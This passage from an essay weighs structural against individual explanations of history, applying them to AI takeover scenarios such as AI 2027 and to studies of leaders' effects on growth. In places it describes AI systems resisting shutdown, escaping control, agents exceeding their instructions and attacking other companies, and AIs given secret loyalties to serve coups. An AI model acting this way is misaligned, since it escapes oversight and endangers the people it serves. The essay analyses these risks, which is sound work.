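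A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement predicted instead that the government would take over AI companies. The reader argued that these companies are so unpopular that presidential candidates would compete to offer the simplest and most drastic remedy. In this prediction, electoral pressure matters more than the winner's judgement.

Plan A is meant to make later leaders' judgement less important. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Then they track down the existing chips, about 98.5 per cent of them by the AI Futures Project's estimate, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, so neither has to trust the other. If China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used them to build dangerous AI, it would need more than a decade to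 gain a decisive advantage. A foolish leader would therefore have much less to gain by cheating than one has today.

As with the storm rule that the head teacher wrote five years before the storm, one person's unusual decision makes the people who come later easier to replace. But a later president could still withdraw openly, and Americans will elect presidents in 2032 and 2036, before the plan is complete. Alexander says the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The United States left it after a change of president, so the agreement had not made the president replaceable.

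The president first chooses among several strategies in 2028 or 2029. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the alternatives to Plan A as sabotaging China, spending some of America's lead on safety, racing at full speed, and halting indefinitely. One of the writers, answering comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, said that the alternatives were less detailed and that some stopped without a definite outcome. This makes it hard to judge how much choosing Plan A mattered, because that depends on how the other plans ended.

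### Endings that depend on conditions

A writer can change the circumstances, rather than give a president better judgement, and work out what people would then do. The scenario of three closely matched companies does this. Its author treated the closeness of the race and the AI's resistance to being shut down as "independent variables", and tried to make most of the other differences from *AI 2027* follow from these two. He also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, so the comparison does not isolate the effects of the two variables.

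In the AI Futures Project's story, a closer race does some good as well as harm, because competition for customers and investors makes the companies release powerful AIs earlier. After one of these AIs causes four deaths in a hospital, the public and the government start to take the danger seriously. When evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, and there is no committee vote. The author gave little weight to the extra haste, because OpenBrain already spends only 3 per cent of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027* and could hardly spend much less.

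More companies also mean more kinds of AI. Suppose each company independently had a 20 per cent chance of building an aligned one. Going from one company to three would raise the chance of at least one aligned AI from 20 to about 49 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 80 to more than 99 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether an aligned AI can protect people from a misaligned one, and the author considers the overall effect uncertain.

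Choices still matter in this story. After the shutdown, more than a dozen countries decide to run copies of Agent-4, and in December 2027 Iran attacks an American company's data centre. On the advice of its own AI, the United States limits its retaliation and avoids a wider war. The AIs then negotiate a settlement that leaves humanity a quarter of the universe's resources.

The author was surprised that his scenario ended so much like the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. He had tried two other endings, and both ran into problems. The resemblance is weak evidence for the structuralist view that different events lead to the same outcome, because members of the group behind *AI 2027* helped him choose the events, and he borrowed the AI that enforces the settlement from their story. He also thought the settlement could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he wrote the version in which it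 holds largely because that was easier to work out. The similar endings may therefore reflect what is easiest to write about.

Some sets of scenarios differ in their conditions, with no branch point such as a vote or presidential decision. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) arranges its five futures by how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the most advanced systems. The UK Government Office for Science used a similar method for its five scenarios for 2030, varying AI's capabilities, safety and ownership, how widely people use it, and relations between countries.

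But a condition in one scenario can be the result of a decision in another. The Centre for Future Generations treats the concentration of AI development as one of the conditions that define a future. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the President changes that concentration within weeks by closing five companies' projects. If a scenario names no decisions, they may have been made before its story begins.

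Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most structural view of who builds the AI. As the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, indicates, they think the result would be the same whoever the builder was. The book tells the story of an invented company whose AI, Sable, escapes and eventually destroys humanity. They present the details as only one possible route and are confident only about the outcome. On their view, a wiser chief executive or a more careful committee would not save anyone if the company still built superintelligence with anything like current methods. They therefore call for governments to stop everyone from building it, a choice that would matter enormously even if it made no difference which leaders signed the agreement.

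## What structuralist historians would predict instead

Yudkowsky and Soares base their forecast on how companies train AI. A structuralist historian would start from the societies those companies work in, and would probably give the committee's vote in *AI 2027* much less influence over the outcome. Predictions attributed to Tolstoy, Marx, Plekhanov, Braudel or the social historians who study protest and work are inferences from their theories, because none of them wrote about AI takeover. Petr Jedlička, Niall Ferguson, and Sayash Kapoor with two colleagues have published their own expectations.

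An inferred prediction needs a date or a measurement. Without one, it is open to Berlin's complaint that no evidence could count against it. Even with one, a match with the events of 2025 and 2026 is weak support, because anyone who infers the prediction in December 2026 already knows what happened, so predictions about 2027 are a fairer test.

### How long a pause can last

Plekhanov thought individuals could change the timing and details of events but not the general trend. In a version of the story that fits his view, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 while DeepCent, two months behind, keeps going. Five weeks later the committee learns that DeepCent has nearly caught up. Two frightened members switch their votes, and OpenBrain starts up a hastily repaired successor. If they don't switch, DeepCent takes the lead with an AI that has the same fault, and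 a Chinese company loses control instead of an American one.

Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid this in their hopeful ending by having the President give OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power. Plekhanov could accept that too, provided the race would have pushed any president towards a similar merger.

A testable structuralist prediction is that no leading company will pause training for longer than its lead while a rival keeps training. A three-month pause would leave a company that was six months ahead still in front, but would put one that was two months ahead a month behind.

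OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the first pause began in late July, after the company's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and lasted two weeks. The second followed an incident on 20 September, when a model under test gained unauthorised access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Chinese news service 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the second pause lasted at most eleven days.

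Both pauses were short enough to fit Plekhanov's theory, but they also fit a theory in which rivals played no part. OpenAI stopped because of a fault and restarted after what Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes as tighter security, much as an airline grounds an aircraft until mechanics have repaired it. Plekhanov's theory requires competition to have cut the repairs short, and a quick restart alone can't show that.

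The events of 12 September are harder for Plekhanov to explain. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. If every competitor wants to slow down, they could in principle agree to do so, but in practice each still has to trust the others. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. Two weeks later Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China. Plekhanov would expect leaders to say they want to slow down but continue because of a rival.

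Anthropic has gone a little further, delaying pre-training of its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), and more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

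That directly contradicts Plekhanov's view, but Amodei also asked Congress for laws, which he would hardly need if one company's good choices were enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five proposed principles for these laws, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement. If Anthropic starts training in January, its delay will have been too short to test Plekhanov's prediction. If it is still holding back next summer while its rivals train larger models, that will be evidence against the prediction.

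A longer slowdown might still fail. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project propose that companies limit the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent a takeover. If so, the cap would change the timing but not the trend, as Robespierre's early death would have done in Plekhanov's example. But Larsen and Dean want governments to use the extra year to put a more durable policy in place, and if governments managed that, the delay would have altered the trend.

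### The committee as a rubber stamp

Tolstoy believed that orders seem powerful because people remember the ones that matched what was already happening. Applied to AI 2027, his view predicts that the committee would vote to continue because thousands of OpenBrain engineers already hand their work to Agent-4 every morning and officials in Washington rely on the results. If the committee voted to slow down, managers would ask for exemptions, engineers would run the old system under a new name, and a month later little would have changed. A vote to slow down would succeed only if the engineers were already too frightened to use Agent-4, in which case the committee would still be following them.

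So if Tolstoy is right, the behaviour of staff and users should change before leaders order the change, and orders that go against that behaviour should fail. Larsen and Dean's proposal would make this easy to check, because companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Suppose a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable, as in Larsen and Dean's example. If that share held steady until leaders ordered a slowdown and then dropped suddenly, the result would count against Tolstoy. His view would be much more plausible if the share had already been falling for months before the order.

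Some of the record supports a Tolstoyan reading. The chief executives called for a slowdown in September only after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, and by then the public had been uneasy for months. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), a Hoover Institution paper finished in June, cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans wanted AI to be regulated. It also describes an executive order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Trump was due to issue the order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, and signed a weaker version on 2 June. A Tolstoyan would point out that the version he signed asked companies to change less, but the episode can just as easily be read as evidence of Sacks's personal influence.

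OpenAI's managers also resembled Tolstoy's generals in that they were dealing with reports of what had already happened, as Napoleon was at Borodino. In late September the company said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites.

But the pauses are strong evidence against Tolstoy. OpenAI's researchers had good professional reasons to keep using their most capable models, yet the company halted the models, even for work that involved no training. Kahn quotes a senior employee as saying that the models would stay off until the systems were more secure. A large organisation stopped using them because its leaders told it to, just as the army at Boulogne turned towards the Danube in 1805 on Napoleon's orders.

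### Work, ownership and protest

Marxists would focus on whom the ten committee members answer to. The executives own shares in OpenBrain, and the officials depend on donors, taxes and voters. In a Marxist version, the struggle outside the committee largely decides its vote. Electricians refuse to connect new data centres, dismissed programmers join them, investors threaten to move their money, and the members follow whichever side is stronger. *AI 2027* briefly mentions a protest by 10,000 people in Washington, which has no obvious effect on the plot. A social historian would ask who the protesters were and what they did next.

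Structuralist historians would predict that people's opinions of AI depend on what they stand to gain or lose from it, and that owners will resist any slowdown that costs them money.

The evidence on whether economic interest determines opinions of AI is mixed. Ferguson cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 per cent, or 16 per cent after allowing for other factors, while employment of older workers rose. If economic interest determined opinion, young people should be the most hostile to AI. But in a poll for The Economist, older voters were more likely to think that AI was moving too fast, although two-thirds of those under 30 also wanted it to slow down. Ferguson finds it striking that Americans turned against AI before they had felt most of its effects.

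Data centres fit the theory better. The people who live near one share its electricity supply but receive little of its profit. They have organised against the owners and won fairly often. In 2025, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion. The dispute has crossed party lines. State legislators introduced around 370 measures on AI in 2026, and nearly a third came from Republican-controlled chambers. This fits the Marxist view that economic interests cut across parties.

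Owners have mostly behaved as structuralists would predict. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules. But Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which may have cost its owners a great deal. However, OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, which might have made it hard to attract new shareholders that year anyway.

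### Chips, electricity and the long run

Braudel would put the vote near the end of a long book. The opening part would describe Taiwan, where one company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and the sources of gas, coal and rare metals the industry depends on. The next would follow the decades of investment in factories and power grids. A chip factory takes years to build, so by the time the committee met, the existing factories and grids would largely have fixed how many chips anyone could use in 2028, and the members could decide only what to run on them.

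On this view, AI's progress over a decade should follow the supply of chips and electricity, and a chart of it should show no visible change when a committee votes or a chief executive leaves. Two years is too short to test this properly, but Ferguson's list of what limits the AI race fits Braudel's approach well. It includes data, computing power, chip factories, the machines that print circuits on chips, electricity, skilled electricians, and up to $9 trillion of capital over five years. It does not list regulation as a limit in the United States.

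Ferguson's history of nuclear energy supports this argument only in part. Chemists in Berlin split the atom in 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb less than seven years later, in July 1945, but the first nuclear power station didn't open until 1951. The world now has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and 436 working reactors. Costs, regulators and public fear slowed the power stations, as Braudel might have expected, but not the bomb, because governments at war were willing to pay almost anything for it. A race for superintelligence could resemble the race for the bomb more than the building of power stations.

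The slow-changing foundations Braudel emphasized may also be less secure than they look. Ferguson thinks China could try to gain control of the chip supply without invading Taiwan, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring the United States to object. A single decision in Beijing could then disrupt an industry that took decades to build. Better software is a separate difficulty, because in *AI 2027* most of the acceleration comes from AIs that find better ways to use the chips they already have. If capabilities rise much faster than computing power in 2027, the number of power stations will be a poor guide to what AI can do.

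### Jedlička's social singularity

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, draws on sociology and the history of technology to criticize AI scenarios. He objects mainly to accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their societies little by little rather than in a sudden takeover. He examines two from 2025. In the one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. In the one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people become less and less necessary as workers, makers of culture and citizens, and institutions slowly stop serving them.

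Jedlička considers both accounts technologically deterministic, meaning that in them technology advances largely under its own momentum while society merely adapts. He grants that this approach is good at identifying hard limits, such as energy. Both accounts also discuss politics and economics, but he complains that all their feedback loops make things worse and that harm never provokes a reaction that reduces it.

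This omission can reverse a forecast. If a harm grows by 10 per cent a year, it will be about 2.6 times as large after ten years. If people who suffer from it also organise and remove 15 per cent of it each year, it will shrink to about half its original size in that time.

Jedlička traces the omission to the theory Kulveit and colleagues chose. They borrowed from the study of systems, which describes how the parts of a society affect one another, and neglected sociologists who start from conflict. They do mention revolt, but they assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička thinks history makes such a quiet surrender unlikely. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

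He concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the Swing Riots he cites, thought those riots achieved more, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Hollywood writers have recently gone on strike for rules about AI, and other opponents of AI have held hunger strikes or tried to spoil the data that companies use for training. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than farm labourers were.

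Jedlička then adds several mechanisms that could redirect AI's course. One is interpretation, because people will react to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. Similarly, a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Beliefs about AI can lead opposing groups to take organised action. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on AI companies, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence.

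Early decisions can also become hard to undo. Britain set the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others in the United States. Choices about whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could be as hard to undo. Political systems will also respond differently to AI. The European Union's welfare states may soften the effects of job losses, while China's Communist Party can restrain both companies and public debate.

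The last group of mechanisms is psychological. In an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, children grew attached within days to robots that could not speak. People who grow up with AI companions may defend them, while others may resist AI because they feel it is taking away their freedom to choose.

These arguments put Jedlička closer to the defenders of contingency than to Plekhanov. He explains events by groups and institutions, but he expects histories to branch and thinks single events, and even the traits of individuals, can matter. So someone can want more sociology in a scenario without wanting it to be more predictable.

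He mainly proposes separating two kinds of "singularity". The technological kind is a threshold in AI itself, such as an intelligence explosion. A social singularity is a break in how society behaves, caused by the expectation that the threshold is near, and it can come before the technological one. If enough people believe that superintelligence is coming and act together to stop it, their belief may prevent it. But people may also ignore warnings, and a government that crushes a revolt may be more firmly in charge than before.

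A month after the paper appeared, four competing companies endorsed a slower pace and OpenAI stopped training for the second time. This looks like early but weak support for Jedlička's theory. The fears behind the companies' statements were partly about disasters that had not happened, as the theory requires, but real attacks by AI agents had also frightened people, and societies ordinarily react to accidents. By his definition, the response must also be strong enough to redirect AI's development, and delays of a few weeks hardly qualify.

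He sets no threshold for "strong enough", which makes the idea hard to test. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before a revolt, so a long calm would not refute him. A firmer prediction might be that by the end of 2028, organised opposition will have forced a leading company or government to abandon a major AI project or suspend it for a year. The blocked data centres suggest that this is possible locally, but nothing comparable has yet happened to a leading company's training programme.

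Jedlička's criticism also applies less to *AI 2027* than to the accounts he chose. He thinks its conflict between the United States and China may be closer to reality than a uniform worldwide decline. Resistance takes time to organise. Gradual disempowerment might allow decades for it, while in the disastrous ending of *AI 2027* humans probably lose their last chance within about two months of the vote. Jedlička accepts that none of his arguments rules out an AI takeover attempt.

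### Slow institutions and impatient leaders

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, share Jedlička's dislike of technological determinism but are less interested in conflict. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive more slowly because people and organisations have to change before they can make much use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption trails invention by decades in fields where mistakes endanger lives.

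Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. They agree with the usual objection to the determinist claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, which is that new drugs need clinical trials, and these take years however quickly an AI designs the drug. But they think this objection is incomplete, because regulators could also find safe ways to make trials faster. They regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. A testable prediction is that the gap between what AI can do in tests and what it has changed in hospitals, courts and offices will stay wide for years.

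That could be right without preventing a takeover. In *AI 2027* the decisive progress happens inside one company, which uses its own AI for research and doesn't need hospitals or courts to adopt it. Slow institutions protect people best from dangers that have to pass through them. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously enough to test whether AI can do open-ended research. In 2026 expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. Results like this go out of date quickly, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

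Ferguson, who defended contingency in *Virtual History*, now gives impersonal forces a large role. He describes two races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. Little besides money and physical supplies restrains either race. He compares the companies to the Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that the authorities can't police. Public anger is the force most likely to check them, and in June he thought the political backlash looked unstoppable.

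Ferguson is also rude about the people in charge, including the heads of the main AI companies and both presidents. If the races are as powerful as he thinks, it isn't obvious why these people's characters matter. Byman and Pollack would say they matter a good deal because power is concentrated and events are moving fast. Ferguson never quite separates personal causes from structural ones. He expects a crisis over Taiwan sooner than most experts do, partly because of what he calls the paranoid psychology of any Marxist-Leninist leader. If any such leader would be paranoid, Xi Jinping is a dispensable actor in Greenstein's sense, and the claim is really about the Chinese political system.

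Ferguson's comparison with Harry Truman does make a claim about individuals, because it assumes that different leaders faced a similar situation. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and Ferguson credits Truman's administration with a self-restraint that he does not see in Washington now. But many other things have changed since 1949, including the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

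Some of the paper is out of date because of events since June. Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement between the superpowers, but in September Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. AI companies have also asked the government to regulate them, which weakens the comparison with Mafia families. However, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that they could not ensure safety alone, so the companies' new caution was far from unanimous. Both of the races Ferguson described were continuing at the end of November.

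### Rulers who no longer need people

Tolstoy's soldiers and Marx's workers could influence events because emperors could not invade without soldiers and owners had nothing to sell without workers. If AI can fight, govern and produce, whoever holds power may no longer need other people, who would then lose this influence. Structural history might then be a poor guide to the future, even if it describes the past accurately.

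Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the political side of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed other people to help, and those people can refuse. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB, but officers declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

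Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs built to obey him alone. A company executive could give AIs a secret loyalty that they keep after the army or the government adopts them. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design.

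Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If AI replaces 15 of them with machines that always obey, the chance rises to 59 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but replacing them would clearly still raise the chance of full obedience. The plotter needs to automate only the jobs of those who could stop him, not the whole economy.

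Ferguson quotes the historian Matthew Lowenstein on what might happen to everyone else. Britain had 3.3 million horses in 1911. By 1965 only 21,000 still worked on its farms, because engines did their work more cheaply. Lowenstein concludes that a weaker creature may thrive while a stronger one finds it useful, but face ruin soon after it stops being useful. The comparison leaves out politics, because horses could not foresee the tractor, vote against it or blockade factories. Jedlička's main argument is that people can anticipate and resist such a change.

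However, they can do so only while someone still needs their cooperation or fears their resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect revolts to fail for this reason, and it is the best answer to Jedlička's criticism of them. A strike works by withholding labour, so it is useless against an owner who no longer employs anyone. Sabotage would also be harder than it was for the Luddites, who could physically reach the machines.

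The argument is strong, but it weakens some structural theories more than others. Theories that explain history through workers and crowds would lose most of their explanatory power. Plekhanov's point about rivals would still hold, because a ruler who needed no subjects would still have to keep up with other rulers who had AI armies. Braudel's emphasis on material limits would also still apply, because the ruler would depend on chips and power stations. Great-man theory would gain the most. A dictator whose orders no officer could refuse would fit Byman and Pollack's first condition better than Napoleon or Hitler did, and his personal wishes would matter enormously even if he had no exceptional ability.

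Ferguson counts the elite engineers in the hundreds and notes that the supply of electricians able to build data centres is limited. For now, these workers could considerably delay a project if they acted together. They will have much less influence once AI can do the research and robots can do the wiring, so anyone who hopes to use that influence has reason to act early.

A ruler with an AI government would still depend on the AI. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, rulers will still need officials who can obstruct them. Otherwise, the ruler's safety depends on the AI's goals, and its copies may all obey or all refuse. Suppose one model runs all 20 units in the earlier example and has the same 90 per cent chance of obeying as each officer had. If its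 copies always decide alike, the coup succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 12, but in the remaining 10 per cent the entire army refuses his orders.

Governments can also deliberately keep some of the old dependence. They could require human officers to approve the use of force, or give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. Amodei's plan, as Huamani describes it, includes outside evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops inside AI companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it. Evaluators with this access might notice an AI with a secret loyalty before an army adopted it.

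Oil offers a partial precedent. A government that relies on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Norway, however, remained a democracy after discovering its large oil fields in 1969. It already had elections, courts and strong trade unions, and its government still needed Norwegians for nearly everything except revenue.

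## How much it matters who is in charge

Economists have tested whether leaders matter less where institutions like Norway's limit their power. Comparing how countries fared under different leaders would be misleading, because economic growth also helps leaders stay in office. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and coups are rarer where the economy is growing fast. A president who wins a second term because the price of copper rose will therefore look like a good manager, and one who loses office in a recession will get no credit for the recovery.

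A leader's death from a heart attack or a plane crash avoids this problem, because its timing has nothing to do with the economy.

### Growth after a leader's death

For *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders who held office in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because the troubles that lead to an assassination may also hurt the economy. They also dropped cases with too little data, which left 57 deaths from illness or accident. For each, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

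Some of the changes were dramatic. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 per cent a year. But growth rates jump about even when nobody dies, so Jones and Olken had to find out whether they changed more than usual after these deaths. They used the following measure:

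J = average of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ² ÷ T)

Here σ is how much a country's growth usually varies from year to year, and T is the number of years in each average, which is five. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1, but it was 1.31. With σ at about 6 percentage points, growth would typically change by 3.8 points from one five-year period to the next by chance alone. After a leader's death, it typically changed by about 4.3 points.

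That extra half a point implies a large effect. If the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated, a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by the square root of (J − 1)σ² ÷ T, or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Such a leader is better than roughly five in six others, and after ten years the country would be about 16 per cent richer than under an average one.

Jones and Olken checked this by treating the deaths as if they had happened five or six years earlier, and found no unusual changes at those dates. On average, growth did not speed up or slow down when a leader died, which is consistent with some of those leaders having been good for the economy and others bad.

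Jones and Olken found that leaders affected growth in autocracies, but detected no effect in democracies. Among autocrats, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, and the effects were strongest where no political parties or legislature restrained the ruler. This is hard to reconcile with Tolstoy's belief that rulers are only labels for events, but it fits Plekhanov's view that a society's organisation determines whose character matters.

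### Assassins who missed

Jones and Olken returned to assassinations in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). A country where someone tries to kill the leader may already be in trouble, but whether the attempt succeeds is largely luck. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there and killed eight people. Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. They focused on the 251 in which the attacker fired a gun or set off another weapon, and compared the countries whose leaders died with those whose leaders survived.

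A country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy after an assassin killed its autocrat than after an attempt failed. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on institutions. The evidence about war was more tentative, but successful assassinations seemed to make small conflicts worse and end large ones sooner.

The 13 points may overstate the effect of an autocrat's death, because an autocrat who survives can use the attack as an excuse to crack down, and Jones and Olken found weak signs that some did. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that institutions entirely explain leaders' influence, since in some of these countries the institutions themselves changed because an assassin happened to succeed.

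### Inbred kings

The effects of a leader's death can show that the change of leader mattered, but not which of the leader's traits made the difference. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied which traits matter by looking at European monarchs between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Heirs took the throne by birth, whether or not they were fit to rule. Their families had also intermarried for generations without knowing that inbreeding damages health and intelligence, so some heirs were impaired for reasons unrelated to the state of the kingdom.

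Geneticists measure inbreeding by the chance that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. This is 6.25 per cent for the child of first cousins and 25 per cent for the child of a brother and sister. Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, had a figure of just over 25 per cent. Half of that came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest from marriages between relatives further back in the family tree. He did not walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who took the throne in 1759, ruled well, and his figure was 3.9 per cent.

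Ottinger and Voigtländer took their ratings of monarchs' ability from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who graded more than 300 monarchs in 1913. Woods also graded how well their states had done, and his opinion of a monarch could have influenced that grade. They therefore added two measures that did not depend on him, the land a state gained or lost during a reign and the change in its urban population. Woods's prejudices would also have worked against the result, because he believed that intermarriage had made royal families more able.

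A state ruled by a monarch one standard deviation more inbred than average ended up with about 5 per cent less territory and 4 per cent less urban population than it otherwise would have. Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to isolate the effect of ability, and estimated that one standard deviation more ability added 16 per cent to territory and 14 per cent to urban population. Abler monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles.

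A monarch's parents might have married within the family because the state was already weak, which would make inbreeding a sign of decline rather than a cause. To rule this out, Ottinger and Voigtländer looked only at the inbreeding that came from earlier generations, which accounted for half of Carlos II's, and found much the same results.

A monarch's ability made no detectable difference to territory or cities where parliaments or other bodies had substantially limited the monarch's power before the reign began. In England, able monarchs did better than poor ones until about 1600, much as in France and Spain, but the pattern disappeared after that as Parliament grew stronger. The estimate for constrained monarchs is the least certain in the study, because inbreeding predicts ability less reliably in that group, but a direct comparison of more and less inbred monarchs supports the same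 conclusion.

This evidence gives little support to Carlyle's great-man theory. The harm came almost entirely from the most inbred 30 per cent of monarchs, so the best evidence in the study concerns the damage done by people who were barely fit to rule. It provides little evidence on whether a ruler like Frederick the Great achieves more than a merely competent king.

### Good leaders and lucky ones

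Knowing that leaders matter on average does not help much in judging a particular one. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth, with a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. Of about 650 leaders who had been in office for at least three years and had complete records, only about 45 had an effect on growth distinguishable from zero.

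It is hard to tell a good leader from a fortunate country. In the simulations, growth varies by about 5 percentage points a year for reasons unrelated to the leader. Over five years in office, luck typically shifts average growth by 5 ÷ √5, or about 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.5 points that typically separate a good leader from an average one. A longer reign gives more data, but it also leaves fewer other leaders of the same country to compare with.

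Easterly and Pennings found that judging leaders by average growth during their tenure produces larger errors than assuming all leaders are equally good. The best estimate of a leader's effect is about a sixth of that figure, so a president whose country grew 3 percentage points faster than normal would get credit for half a point.

Some of the leaders who stood out were famous, such as Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, who came top. The worst was Raoul Cédras, a Haitian general few people now remember, who overthrew an elected president in 1991. Foreign governments responded with sanctions that crippled the economy. Autocrats vary more in quality than democratic leaders, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, so autocrats did not dominate the list. The later version of the study, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings 2025), still found them not much more likely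 to stand out than democratic leaders.

This does not contradict Jones and Olken. If someone tosses each of 1,000 coins ten times, the results can show that many of the coins are biased without showing which ones. But it is a problem for biographers, and for anyone who hopes to use past results to choose the right person to run a government or an AI company.

### When selection makes leaders alike

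Jones and Olken may have found no effect in democracies because leaders there have too little power to affect growth, or because they have plenty but use it in the same way as their successors would. They acknowledged that their test would find nothing in either case. If the correlation in quality between one leader and the next were 0.9, for instance, the test statistic J would fall from 1.31 to 1.03, even if every leader had as much power as before.

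Gautam Mukunda, then at Harvard Business School, built a theory on the second possibility in his 2012 book *Indispensable*. LeadershipNow's *Do Leaders Really Matter?* (2012) reports that he measured a leader's impact against what the most likely alternative leader would have done. This is close to Greenstein's question of whether an actor is dispensable, but Mukunda also asked how the candidates had been chosen. If an organisation watches people for decades and promotes only those it approves of, its final candidates will be similar, and it will hardly matter which of them gets the job. He called such leaders filtered. The Drucker Institute's *A Great Leader, Filtered Or Unfiltered* gives his example of Jack Welch, who ran General Electric for twenty years. Mukunda thought that without Welch, another of the company's executives would have done very similar things.

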